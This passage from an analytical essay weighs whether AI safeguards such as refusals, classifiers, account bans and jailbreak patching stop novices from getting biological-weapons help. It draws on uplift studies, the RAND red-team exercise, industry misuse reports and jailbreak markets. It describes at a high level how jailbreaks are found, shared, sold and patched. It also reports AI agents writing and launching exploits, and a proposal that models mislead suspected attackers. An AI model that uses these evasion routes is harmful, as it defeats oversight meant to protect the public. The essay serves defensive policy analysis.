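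In a more recent experiment, untrained people succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts at a much easier task. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people in South Korea who had faced prejudice for attending regional universities, and asked them to get chatbots to make stereotyped statements about such graduates. They chose participants for that experience, not for skill with AI. Chatbots have no classifier trained to catch condescension about provincial universities, so the success rate is weak evidence about weapons questions. The study also had no comparison group of specialists.

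The available evidence on getting past stronger safeguards comes from skilled attackers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers attacking safeguards on released models. The researchers chose which jailbreaks to include, though, so the collection does not prove that novices find none. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), jailbreaks that experts assembled beat undirected random search on every model, but on the two most susceptible models both approaches succeeded in much the same areas. Random search needs persistence more than skill, so on a weakly protected model a persistent novice with some software might get a good part of what an expert gets.

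Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well untrained people and specialists can get weapons questions past the classifiers of 2025 and 2026. The claim that novices can't jailbreak the best-protected models is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

### Refusals, classifiers and bans

Whether a novice gets through depends a good deal on which safeguard they meet. Refusal training is the weakest on its own. A refusal delays users by a few seconds, and they know at once that the attempt failed, so they can reword the request or try another company's model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the four models refused the long virology task, which would be little obstacle to someone with access to all four. Refusals stop people who give up easily and people who ask for something every capable model refuses.

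Classifiers make jailbreaking harder for a novice, who has to get past both the classifier and the model on one question after another. Very few people managed that in Anthropic's public challenge, and the entrants were presumably better at it than the average novice. But a classifier covers only the topics its developer has defined. Developers leave much of general biology open to avoid getting in the way of ordinary biologists, and a novice can use all of it.

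Account bans limit how many times an attacker can fail, which hinders novices most because they fail more often. Suppose each of a novice's attempts has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others. With 100 attempts, the novice has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after five blocked attempts, that chance falls to about 10%. An expert who succeeds on half of all attempts would still have a 97% chance within five. Bans therefore widen the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers, which supports the argument for moderate safeguards.

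The novice can open another account after a ban. Ten accounts would give him 50 attempts and a 64% chance, so how well bans work depends on how well the company recognises returning users. Identity checks help it do so. Bans also don't affect models that people run on their own computers, because there is no account to close.

If a quarter or so of regular users have at some point tried to get around a refusal, mostly out of curiosity or for fun, a company that banned people at the first attempt would also lose many harmless customers. Companies can be stricter about weapons questions, where fewer people have an innocent reason to keep trying, but students and biologists will sometimes trigger a classifier by accident. A novice therefore probably gets several attempts before the company acts.

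### Answers that a novice cannot check

A novice who gets an answer still has to decide whether to believe it. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to submit their best guess every half hour and rate their confidence from 1 to 100. When completely confident, participants with models were right about 45% of the time, and those without were right about 35% of the time. Models therefore improved novices' judgment of their own answers, but that judgment was still poor.

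Participants with models may have given more confident wrong answers than participants without them. A larger share of their confident answers was right, but they reported confidence near the maximum far more often. Such a mistake would lose a mark in an exam but could waste weeks in a laboratory, because someone who is sure of a wrong instruction has no reason to check it when the experiment fails.

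Of the novices, 83% were labelled as verifying a model's output at some point, and about half as unsure which model to trust. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question and went to outside sources to settle it. Comparing models can't reveal an error they all share, and settling a disagreement this way requires the user to understand the outside source, which several participants without models said they could not do.

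Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That makes sense when a model has far more knowledge than its user, because the user's corrections will often be wrong. But it also roughly limits a novice's results to the model's. The exception was a very hard general exam, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of that exam's questions online, however, so the lead may not reflect much judgement by the novices.

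In a very small study, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), people with no professional background in computer security got advice from a chatbot, and for some of them the advice was deliberately bad. The participants who trusted the bad chatbot chose short passwords built on names, as it had advised. Most adults have heard password advice many times, but few novices have similar knowledge to help them spot errors in a virology protocol.

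Checking the model's answers matters more as a task gets longer. Suppose a procedure has five steps, each answer from the model is right 45% of the time, and errors are independent. A novice who accepts every answer gets all five steps right 1.8% of the time. A trained person who notices and corrects half of the errors gets each step right 72.5% of the time and all five right 20% of the time, so they are about eleven times as likely to finish with the same model and access. Better models would shrink this gap. If each answer were right 95% of the time, the novice would succeed 77% of the time and the trained person 88%.

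Jailbreaks can widen the gap between specialists and novices again. When a jailbreak lowers the quality of the answers, a specialist may notice and try something else, while a novice has nothing to compare the answers with.

Zhang and colleagues propose that models deliberately give determined users plausible but wrong answers instead of refusing, because a refusal is easy to recognise and sends the user elsewhere. Scale AI repeats the suggestion. Their study had no group that received misleading answers, so it did not test the idea. The approach would probably work best on novices, who are the least able to catch a false answer. It would work much less well on trained people, and it would harm honest users whom the system had misjudged, such as a student whose question looked suspicious. Users would also learn about the practice before long, and would then have good reason to compare several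 models before trusting any of them.

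## Whether domain expertise and jailbreaking skill occur in the same people

Safeguards that stop most novices still let some people through. The third premise of the argument is that would-be attackers who can jailbreak a model also have enough domain expertise not to need its help. This could be false even if nearly all novices fail to get past the safeguards.

Domain expertise and jailbreaking skill are independent if specialists are as likely as anyone else to be good at jailbreaking, linked if they are more likely, and opposed if they are less likely. The invented example in the first section had 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 100 were trained and 38 got past the safeguards. The table keeps the 38 and changes only how many of them are trained. As before, a novice gains 1 percentage point from the model.

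| Relation between the skills | Trained people who get through | Novices who get through | Extra successes if the trained gain 0.1 points | Extra successes if the trained gain 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposed** | 0 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| **Independent** | 3.8 | 34.2 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| **Linked** | 20 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

If people with domain expertise also tend to be good at jailbreaking, the risk is lower when trained people gain little from a model's help and higher when they gain a lot. The argument that jailbreakers are experts anyway is reassuring only if experts gain little. The planning trials described earlier suggest that trained people now gain a good deal. If so, a defender of moderate safeguards has to argue instead that hardly anyone who means harm has both skills.

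### Why the skills might go together or apart

Biological expertise and jailbreaking skill have little in common. People learn laboratory work over years, from supervisors, in institutions that own the equipment, whereas they learn to jailbreak mostly on their own, by trying things on a model and reading what other people have tried. Being able to culture cells is very weak evidence that someone can or can't jailbreak a model, so a reasonable first guess is that the two skills are independent.

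Years of laboratory work leave less time to learn jailbreaking, which makes the two skills less likely to occur in the same person. Specialists also have less reason to learn it, since they can ask a colleague or get approved access to a version of the model with fewer safeguards, as some of Anthropic's customers do.

Patience, education and general ability help with both domain expertise and jailbreaking, so people who are good at one may tend to be good at the other. Domain expertise also helps with jailbreaking directly, because a specialist can tell whether a jailbroken answer is any good.

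Specialists may not need much jailbreaking skill if they can use existing methods. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), who research biological threats, wanted a model to answer as many as possible of 1,010 questions about bacterial weapons so that experts could grade the answers. They used two known jailbreaking methods, found both easy to apply, and ended up with refusals to only about 8% of the prompts. This is weak evidence about well-protected models, because they had picked an open model that refused little to begin with (they withheld its name for that reason).

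### The RAND exercise

One published exercise compared people with different mixes of domain expertise and jailbreaking skill on the same task. RAND, an American research organisation, ran it in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. In 15 teams of three, 45 researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

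Twelve of the teams were mixed, and RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with language model experience. It wrote four scenarios, among them a doomsday cult and a private military company, and gave each scenario to three mixed teams. One of the three had only the internet, while the other two also had a language model, called A or B in the report, with its safeguards on. Every team received a short introduction to using such models that included guidance on jailbreaking.

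Experts in biology and in security scored each plan for feasibility from 1 to 9. A plan's overall score, which RAND calls viability, is the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). An uneven plan therefore gets a lower overall score than a balanced plan with the same total. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while scores of 3 and 3 give 3.

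The models made no detectable difference. Mixed teams averaged 3.30 with a model and 3.52 without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. No plan reached the range that RAND called satisfactory, which starts at 7. With so few teams, Mouton and colleagues could have detected a difference of about one point, but not a much smaller one.

Two of the other three teams consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. RAND added the third, a team of proficient jailbreakers with no background in biology or operations, after the mixed teams had trouble getting useful answers. All three worked on the same scenario, so the table compares them with the mixed teams that also had that scenario.

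| Team | Tools | Viability score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixed** | Internet | 3.57 |
| **Mixed** | Internet and model A | 2.37 |
| **Mixed** | Internet and model B | 3.24 |
| **Operational experience only** | Internet and model A | 2.12 |
| **Operational experience only** | Internet and model B | 1.25 |
| **Jailbreakers** | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

The jailbreakers' plan had the highest score of all 15. It also had the highest operational score and tied for the second-highest biological score, in a scenario that the experts thought was among the harder ones. The two teams with only operational experience came last and third from last.

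Mouton and colleagues reviewed the team's chat logs, talked to its members and concluded that jailbreaking had not influenced the result. They therefore reject the inference that jailbreaking skill makes up for missing expertise. The team earned its biological score by diligently reading the academic literature, and it did not use the model or any jailbreak for the main tactics of its plan.

They also warn that the score is not quite comparable with the other teams' scores. The team started and finished later than the others, and only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion that the other plans received. That discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point from the jailbreakers' score gives 4.74, which would be second overall, behind a mixed team on a different scenario that scored 5.11. It would still be more than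 a point above any other team's score on their own scenario.

If the explanation about reading is right, three people with no background in biology earned one of the best biological scores in the exercise by reading, which suggests that they were unusually good at learning an unfamiliar subject. People who are good at jailbreaking may often be like that, and if so, general ability links the two skills. But these jailbreakers were also professional researchers whom RAND or its partner, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, had chosen for the study, and the typical jailbreaker on an internet forum may be quite different. Luck is also a perfectly good explanation, because this was only one team and no second team of jailbreakers worked without a model.

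The mixed teams' results suggest that getting past a model's safeguards is different from getting useful help from it. On the scenario in the table, the mixed team with model B said it could "easily get around its safeguards", but it scored below the team that had only the internet. On another scenario, a team that was pleased with the information it got from model B received the lowest score of all the mixed teams. Models from 2023 were much weaker than today's, so the finding that they gave no help can't be relied on for current models. The finding that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a model has probably held up better.

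### What real attackers have tried

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Most of the cases involve hacking, fraud and propaganda, so the reports are weak evidence about anyone who wants a biological weapon, but they are nearly the only evidence on how real attackers behave when a model refuses.

Early on, attackers' jailbreak attempts were amateurish. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes them in a heading as "Basic and based on publicly available prompts". The users included state-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries, and according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, they found no novel techniques. Fortune (2025) described a group that entered several published jailbreaks into Gemini, Google's model, to get code for an attack tool. Google reported that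 Gemini refused and the user gave up.

These were professional hackers, but their expertise had not made them skilled at jailbreaking. They may simply not have bothered to learn. A state-backed group can write its own attack tools, and Google found that such groups used Gemini mainly to save time on research and coding. People who expect to save an afternoon will not work for 33 hours on a jailbreak, as the successful entrants in Anthropic's public challenge did. The reports also cover only attackers whom the companies noticed, and the best jailbreakers are presumably the hardest to notice.

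Attackers put in more effort once models became more useful. By November 2025, Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, was describing attackers who had moved beyond using AI to save time and were trying out AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google listed social engineering aimed at the model's safeguards among their newer tactics. In the same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had jailbroken its model Claude and used it against about 30 organisations, breaking into a few of them. The group evidently had both domain expertise and jailbreaking skill. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* gives Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points per target.

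Other attackers had only one of the two skills. In August 2025 Anthropic described a person in Britain who was selling ransomware and seemed unable to build working malware without Claude. This is the novice who gets through, in the top right-hand cell of the first section's table. OpenAI, however, reported in October 2025 that the attackers it had caught were mostly using AI to speed up old methods, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

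A year later, some of the work no longer needed a person. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found a server on which a group of AI agents compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, wrote an attack on the flaw and launched it. The system was connected to several leading commercial models and to models running locally, which have no accounts for a company to close. In the same period, hundreds of AI-written attacks on two newly repaired flaws appeared online, and none worked. So the field now has skilled operators who automate their work and many people who publish whatever the model gives them.

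### Biology and cyber attack

There are good reasons to expect hacking and jailbreaking skill in the same people. A hacker looks for inputs that a system's designers did not anticipate, and a jailbreaker does the same to a model, so someone who enjoys one will probably enjoy the other. Both also give quick feedback. A hacker can run code from a jailbroken model and see within seconds whether it works, while a biologist may wait weeks to find out whether an answer was useful.

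Computer break-ins are also profitable, so many people with the skills have a motive to misuse them, and criminals can make a career of it. Many others practise attacks lawfully for a living. Most of the tools that Google saw attackers using are open-source programs for security testing. Almost nobody makes a living by attacking people with pathogens, and nobody can practise such attacks lawfully.

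The early reports show that even in hacking, the link between expertise and jailbreaking skill was weaker than these reasons suggest. It seems to have grown as models became worth jailbreaking, and the same could happen in biology. If virologists now lack jailbreaking skill, it may be because they have had no reason to jailbreak the models available so far.

Evidence from hacking also supports the case for safeguards against weapons work in one respect. A hacker who jailbreaks a model can attack many targets within hours and correct mistakes just as quickly, whereas someone with biological instructions still has to do the laboratory work. Even if domain expertise and jailbreaking skill became as common in biology as in hacking, a jailbreak would probably lead to harm more slowly and less often there.

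### Groups and hired help

A group needs each skill only once, which changes the arithmetic a great deal.

Suppose 10% of would-be attackers have domain expertise, 2% have jailbreaking skill, and a group is drawn from them at random. If the skills are independent, the chance that a group of n people has both is (1 − 0.9ⁿ) × (1 − 0.98ⁿ). The table shows this chance and the chances in the two extreme cases, where no one has both skills and where every jailbreaker is also a domain expert.

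| Relation between the skills | One person | Group of three | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully opposed** | 0% | 1.1% | 11% |
| **Independent** | 0.2% | 1.6% | 12% |
| **Fully linked** | 2% | 5.9% | 18% |

Whether a lone attacker has both skills depends almost entirely on how often the two occur in the same person. This hardly matters for a group of ten, because even if no individual had both skills, 11% of randomly formed groups of that size would include both. Real groups do not form at random, and one that knows which skill it lacks can recruit someone who has it, although each new recruit might talk to the police.

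If the domain expert and the jailbreaker are different people, the jailbreaker does not know what to ask and cannot judge the answers, so the expert has to work alongside them. That seems workable. In Anthropic's exercise on plant disease, biologists paired with someone skilled at using models did very well, though they were working without safeguards in the way.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the usual example of a violent group with trained members. It recruited scientists, including Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist, and Seiichi Endo, who had done graduate work in virology. Its chemists made the nerve agent sarin, which members released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Its biological programme, which Endo ran, killed nobody despite repeated attempts. Mouton and colleagues attribute that failure to a lack of understanding of the bacterium involved.

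Endo was trained in virology, but the cult worked mainly with bacteria. The uplift trials suggest that people like him, who have training and equipment but lack a neighbouring speciality, gain most from a good model. Nobody can know whether a model would have made the programme succeed, since the cult also had organisational problems. But the case is evidence that trained attackers can still need help, because Aum had money, laboratories, motive and scientists and still lacked knowledge that it could not find.

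It also would not have needed a jailbreaker among its members, because people now sell that service. In late 2024 Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft described three groups in the network. Creators built tools for misusing AI services, providers adapted the tools and sold access to them, and users bought access to make content the services forbid, including sexual images of celebrities. The network got in with stolen customer credentials, and its users needed neither jailbreaking skill nor accounts of their own.

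The market has grown since. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* covers Google's February 2026 report, which described sellers passing off jailbroken public models as custom-built attack tools. By November, criminals were breaking into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI services and resell the access through underground shops, which cost some victims over $100,000 a day. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that Google found prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies measure usage) on Russian- and Chinese-language markets. Sellers also offered models with their safeguards disabled.

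At those prices, if an answer takes 2,000 tokens, 100 answers would cost between 2 cents and $5, and that is more than the "dozens" Anthropic expects a non-expert to need. But this access may not help much with weapons. Stolen access to a well-protected model is still subject to its classifiers, a model that writes malware without complaint may refuse questions about pathogens or answer them badly, and a novice cannot tell whether the seller is a fraud. A buyer also leaves traces with a criminal who might betray him. Still, the trade lets people use a jailbroken model without having the skill to jailbreak it themselves, and published jailbreaks do the same for free.

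### Ability and motive

The argument depends on the two skills being rare among people who mean harm, so motive is a third factor that has to coincide with them. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, centres his case about biological weapons on the claim that mass killing takes both ability and motive, which so far have rarely occurred in the same person. He argues that someone able to make a biological weapon is likely to have a doctorate, a career, a disciplined character and a great deal to lose, while people who want to kill strangers in large numbers seldom have the discipline to get that far. Amodei fears that a capable model would break this pattern by giving a disturbed person the abilities of a trained virologist.

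The record of past attacks partly fits Amodei's pattern. Mouton and colleagues count 36 attacks with a biological weapon among the 209,706 in the Global Terrorism Database over about 50 years, or roughly one in 5,800. The median death toll of the 36 was zero. But the count could be low because skilled people do not want to attack or because attacks are too hard, and the database cannot separate these causes. Exceptions to the pattern include Aum and Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence scientist who the FBI concluded had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

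Amodei's argument about domain expertise does not carry over to jailbreaking skill. Years of training and employment filter out many dangerous people before they become virologists, or at least give them something to lose. No similar process screens people who learn to jailbreak a chatbot. Many ordinary users have tried to get round a refusal, mostly for fun, and a person can become good at it alone at home. There is no particular reason to think that people with violent motives are worse at jailbreaking than other people. If this is right, the protection Amodei describes comes entirely from the difficulty of the science, which an unrestricted model reduces.

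Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modeled this in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). In their model, an attacker must pass a chain of steps. Attackers differ in power, meaning skill and resources, and weak attackers far outnumber strong ones. The chance of passing each step rises with power, and the chances multiply along the chain, as in the earlier example of a protocol with 18 possible mistakes. Sandberg and Nelson found that when there are many steps, a successful attack most likely comes from a powerful attacker. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source.

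An invented case shows how fast this happens. It has 1,000 weak actors who pass each step 30% of the time and ten strong actors who pass each step 90% of the time. These numbers are far too high to be realistic, and only the pattern matters.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.006 | 3.5 |
| **5** | 2.4 | 5.9 |
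| **3** | 27 | 7.3 |

Suppose the chain has five steps and an unrestricted model does two of them for anyone who asks. Everyone then faces three steps, and the weak actors' share of successes rises from under a third to nearly four-fifths. If safeguards let only 2% of the weak actors and 20% of the strong ones use the model this way, expected successes fall to 2.9 for the weak actors and 6.2 for the strong ones, close to what they would be without the model. Most of that protection comes from keeping the weak actors out, and it disappears if they can buy or copy a working jailbreak, because they then face only three steps again.

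## How shared jailbreaks carry skill from experts to novices

The four successful entrants in Anthropic's public challenge each spent at least 33 hours finding a universal jailbreak, but a novice could copy one from a web page in a minute. The second premise, that novices cannot jailbreak, therefore depends on how hard it is for a novice to get and use a jailbreak that someone else has found.

The table follows a jailbreak from its discovery until the developer patches it, which means changing the safeguards so that the jailbreak stops working.

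| Stage | Skill the attacker's side needs | What can stop the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **A specialist finds it** | A lot of jailbreaking skill, and some way to judge the answers | Classifiers that make the search long |
| **The finder publishes or sells it** | Almost none | A reward for reporting it to the developer instead |
| **A novice gets hold of it** | Enough to tell a working jailbreak from a dead or fake one | Scarcity, and the cost and risk of buying |
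| **The novice uses it for weeks** | Enough domain expertise to ask useful questions and check the answers | Worse answers, questions on which it fails, account bans |
| **The developer notices and patches it** | A lot of jailbreaking skill again, to find another | The patch, unless the novice already has the answers |

Only the first and last stages take rare jailbreaking skill. A shared jailbreak doesn't teach a novice how to jailbreak, but he doesn't need to learn until it stops working.

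### Why weapons work needs a universal jailbreak

Anthropic expects that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It bases this on talks with biosecurity specialists, from which it concluded that the work is prone to failure and often has one or more bottleneck steps. Because a single answer would help little on this view, the company did not design its stronger safeguards to block single, commonly available facts, although they often do.

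This reasoning led Anthropic in May 2025 to focus on what it calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks". A universal jailbreak is highly effective if the model's answers stay nearly as specific and correct as they would be without safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, kept this priority. The company is less concerned about jailbreaks that work only briefly or make the model much worse.

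Anthropic treats both properties as matters of degree, and small differences matter a great deal. Suppose a project needs answers to 30 questions, and a jailbreak works on each one independently with the same probability.

| Share of questions on which it works | Average number unanswered | Chance that it works on all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 0.3 | 74% |
| **90%** | 3 | 4% |
| **60%** | 12 | about 1 in 4.5 million |

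All three would count as universal if the test is a majority of questions, but the more universal a jailbreak is, the more of its finder's skill it passes on. A skilled jailbreaker could adapt the 90% version to the three questions on which it fails, but a novice who copied it probably could not and would have to find those answers elsewhere. That is easy if they are in a textbook and may be impossible if one of them concerns the bottleneck step.

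This kind of jailbreak is still easy to find for models without classifiers. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that many were publicly known and could get around the refusals of most such models, so novices can already use experts' jailbreaks on models that rely on refusal training alone.

### Finding a jailbreak

Even the four people who answered every question in the public challenge had no method that worked every time. According to Anthropic, the sixth question took them at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader, and after seven answers the eighth still took at least three hours of active work. The grader told entrants whether an answer contained the right details. A real attacker has no grader, so a jailbreaker without domain expertise would have trouble telling whether the model had given him the right details or just an answer.

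Later classifiers have held up better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that red teamers attacked a newer system for more than 1,700 hours without finding an attack that produced answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The system costs a fortieth as much to run as the classifier the researchers compared it with and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which makes it easier for a company to leave it on for all users.

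If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,700 hours is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as one in about 570 hours. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, has averaged more than 100 active participants a month. If each of them spent ten hours a month on it, they might find one or two universal jailbreaks a month at that upper limit, though the true rate could be far lower.

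Models can also supply jailbreaking skill. Anthropic found that its automated red-teaming system did at least as well as the best human entries in its bounty.

### Publishing, selling or reporting

Whether a jailbreak helps anyone else depends on what its finder does with it. Anthropic set up its bounty partly to draw in jailbreaks that people might otherwise have sold, shared or kept to themselves. The top payment rose from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026. For 50 hours of work, the average among the four successful entrants, that is $520 an hour rising to $900. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a finder who takes the money agrees not to publish the jailbreak.

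Anthropic expects few people to have a reason to look for jailbreaks of its strongest classifiers, because these cover a small number of topics. A user who wants rude jokes or violent fiction never has to defeat them, and a scientist whose legitimate work they block can apply for an exemption. This reasoning leaves out people who jailbreak for the reputation. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny posted an alleged bypass. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had got dangerous content past its strongest safeguards.

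A jailbreak prompt may stop a model from refusing and still be blocked by a separate classifier when the subject is weapons. A novice who copied such a prompt would find that it worked on other subjects but not on the weapons questions he cared about. Public jailbreaks also stop working over time, and a novice can find out which ones still work only by trying them, which gives the company running the model a chance to notice him.

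Anthropic thinks it unlikely that an attacker would buy a private universal jailbreak. A buyer could report it and claim the bounty, so the seller would have to trust the attacker to keep quiet. Buying it would also expose the attacker to detection.

The argument is weaker when a seller keeps the jailbreak secret and sells access to a jailbroken model instead, as some of the criminal networks described earlier do, because the buyer then has nothing to report. The bounty is also open only to approved participants, so a criminal who bought a jailbreak might be unable or unwilling to collect it. But a seller who provides access sees the buyer's questions, and one who is willing to help with fraud may still turn away a customer who asks about pathogens.

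In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox found sellers on the messaging service Telegram advertising jailbreaks for Claude 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but none for Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5 (*LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, 2026). These advertisements are poor evidence that the jailbreaks work.

### What a novice gets from someone else's jailbreak

Anthropic tested this transfer in 2025. It recruited 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no background in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a model with its safeguards on, plus a tool that applied an expert red teamer's jailbreak for them. People with long experience in biosecurity graded the plans.

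The group using the jailbroken model did no better than the group with only internet access, while the group using the unrestricted model did significantly better than both. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less capable.

The design favoured the jailbreak in two ways. The tool did all the jailbreaking, so the participants needed no skill at it, and because of early technical trouble they had three days to finish instead of two. Anthropic also checked that they could get virology answers out of the model, but the answers didn't help them much. However, with eight people in each group the trial would have missed a modest benefit, and it tested a single jailbreak on a model that is now old. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks have the same effect.

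Newer evidence suggests that many jailbreaks degrade models less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu and colleagues measured how much performance models lost under the 28 jailbreaks mentioned earlier. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting. If stronger models generally lose less, the protection that Anthropic observed in 2025 will shrink as models improve. In February 2026 the company still partly relied on this protection, writing that, based on limited testing, most jailbreaks it had seen appeared to degrade the model, sometimes substantially.

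Losses of this size compound over a long project. Suppose an unrestricted model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, a project needs ten correct answers, and errors are independent. The table applies the two average losses to this hypothetical model.

| Version of the model | Each answer right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted** | 95% | 60% |
| **Jailbroken, 7.7% loss** | 88% | 27% |
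| **Jailbroken, 33.1% loss** | 64% | 1% |

A 7.7% loss in performance here cuts the chance of ten correct answers by more than half. The user is still 25 times as likely to get them as someone whose jailbreak reduces the model's performance by a third. The real gap is probably smaller, because users can ask again or compare answers.

A shared jailbreak passes on jailbreaking skill but no domain expertise. A novice who receives one gains the access of a skilled jailbreaker but is still a novice in the laboratory, so he moves from the top left cell of the first section's table to the top right.

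### Noticing and patching

Widely shared jailbreaks are unlikely to last long, mainly because the developer can also find any jailbreak that novices can find with a search engine. A jailbreak that its owner uses quietly may last for months, but it reaches few people.

In 2025, Anthropic described how it would patch a known jailbreak. A language model writes many variations on the jailbreak, and the company trains a new classifier to block them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing one to two hours, though deploying the classifier can take days. Anthropic expected to fix most problems in one to ten days, but a jailbreak that exposed a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months.

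Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, sorted by date. Training the classifier on variations of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult science questions. The result shows that a patch works against later attacks by the same group of testers, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of jailbreak that none of them had thought of.

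Anthropic forecast in May 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. Over a 90-day project, that is 9 to 18 days of access or fewer. This would seriously hinder a novice who needs advice whenever something goes wrong in the laboratory, particularly if he has to find a new jailbreak for each period of access, but it would hardly hinder someone who can ask everything in one sitting and save the answers. The forecast is therefore reassuring only if weapons work requires sustained help.

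As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for its classifiers that had become public since their launch in May 2025. The companies it pays to search criminal forums had found none in private spaces either, but Anthropic said it could not tell whether none existed or the searchers had failed to get into the right places.

Anthropic learned of jailbreaks through its bounty and outside testers. Fixing them took longer than it had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. Until a patch is ready, a privately reported jailbreak is harmless only if nobody else finds it or leaks it. Anthropic takes comfort from the fact that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, since a patch for one may stop others that the company has never seen. But the overlap also makes it more likely that someone else will find the same jailbreak before it is fixed.

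In May 2025, Anthropic called it unlikely that an attacker would find a jailbreak unaided. In February 2026 it called this "plausible", though it added that extensive red teaming had produced only a limited number of universal jailbreaks.

An attacker who keeps a jailbreak to himself will not show up in a bounty or on a forum. The likeliest way to catch him is offline monitoring, in which slower and more thorough classifiers check conversations afterwards. In 2025 Anthropic listed offline monitoring among its ways of discovering jailbreaks in use, but by February 2026 it had made the method a lower priority for biology because it did not find the results "actionable enough". Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) still includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026.

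Amazon researchers found a narrow way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that by the end of the month, three weeks after the model's release, a new classifier blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A company that patches every jailbreak in this way will gradually annoy more of its honest customers, so it has a reason to leave minor jailbreaks unpatched.

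Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that it had not run its blocking classifiers on conversations with contractors for eleven months. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report. In February, Anthropic had written that it expected classifier failures that let harmful questions be answered to be rare, and that it would regard one as somewhat like a period when universal jailbreaks were available, although worse.

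The comparison isn't exact, because contractors are a limited group whom the company can identify and outsiders could not have joined them. But any contractor who wanted weapons help would have faced only the model's own refusals, for which public jailbreaks exist. The lapse also counts against the company's belief that it would quickly notice a gap in its defences, since this one was in its own systems and lasted most of a year.

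### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Until 2026 developers had no agreed way to say how bad a particular jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft covers only cyber security, but it separates the same two skills as the argument about attackers does. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
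- **Breadth:** how many different tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and jailbreaking skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the method.

The first axis concerns domain expertise and the third jailbreaking skill, and a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The company can then raise the level, for instance if it cannot quickly patch the jailbreak, but it cannot lower it.

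An invented example shows how the score changes as a jailbreak passes from expert to novice, assuming every axis runs from 0 to 4.

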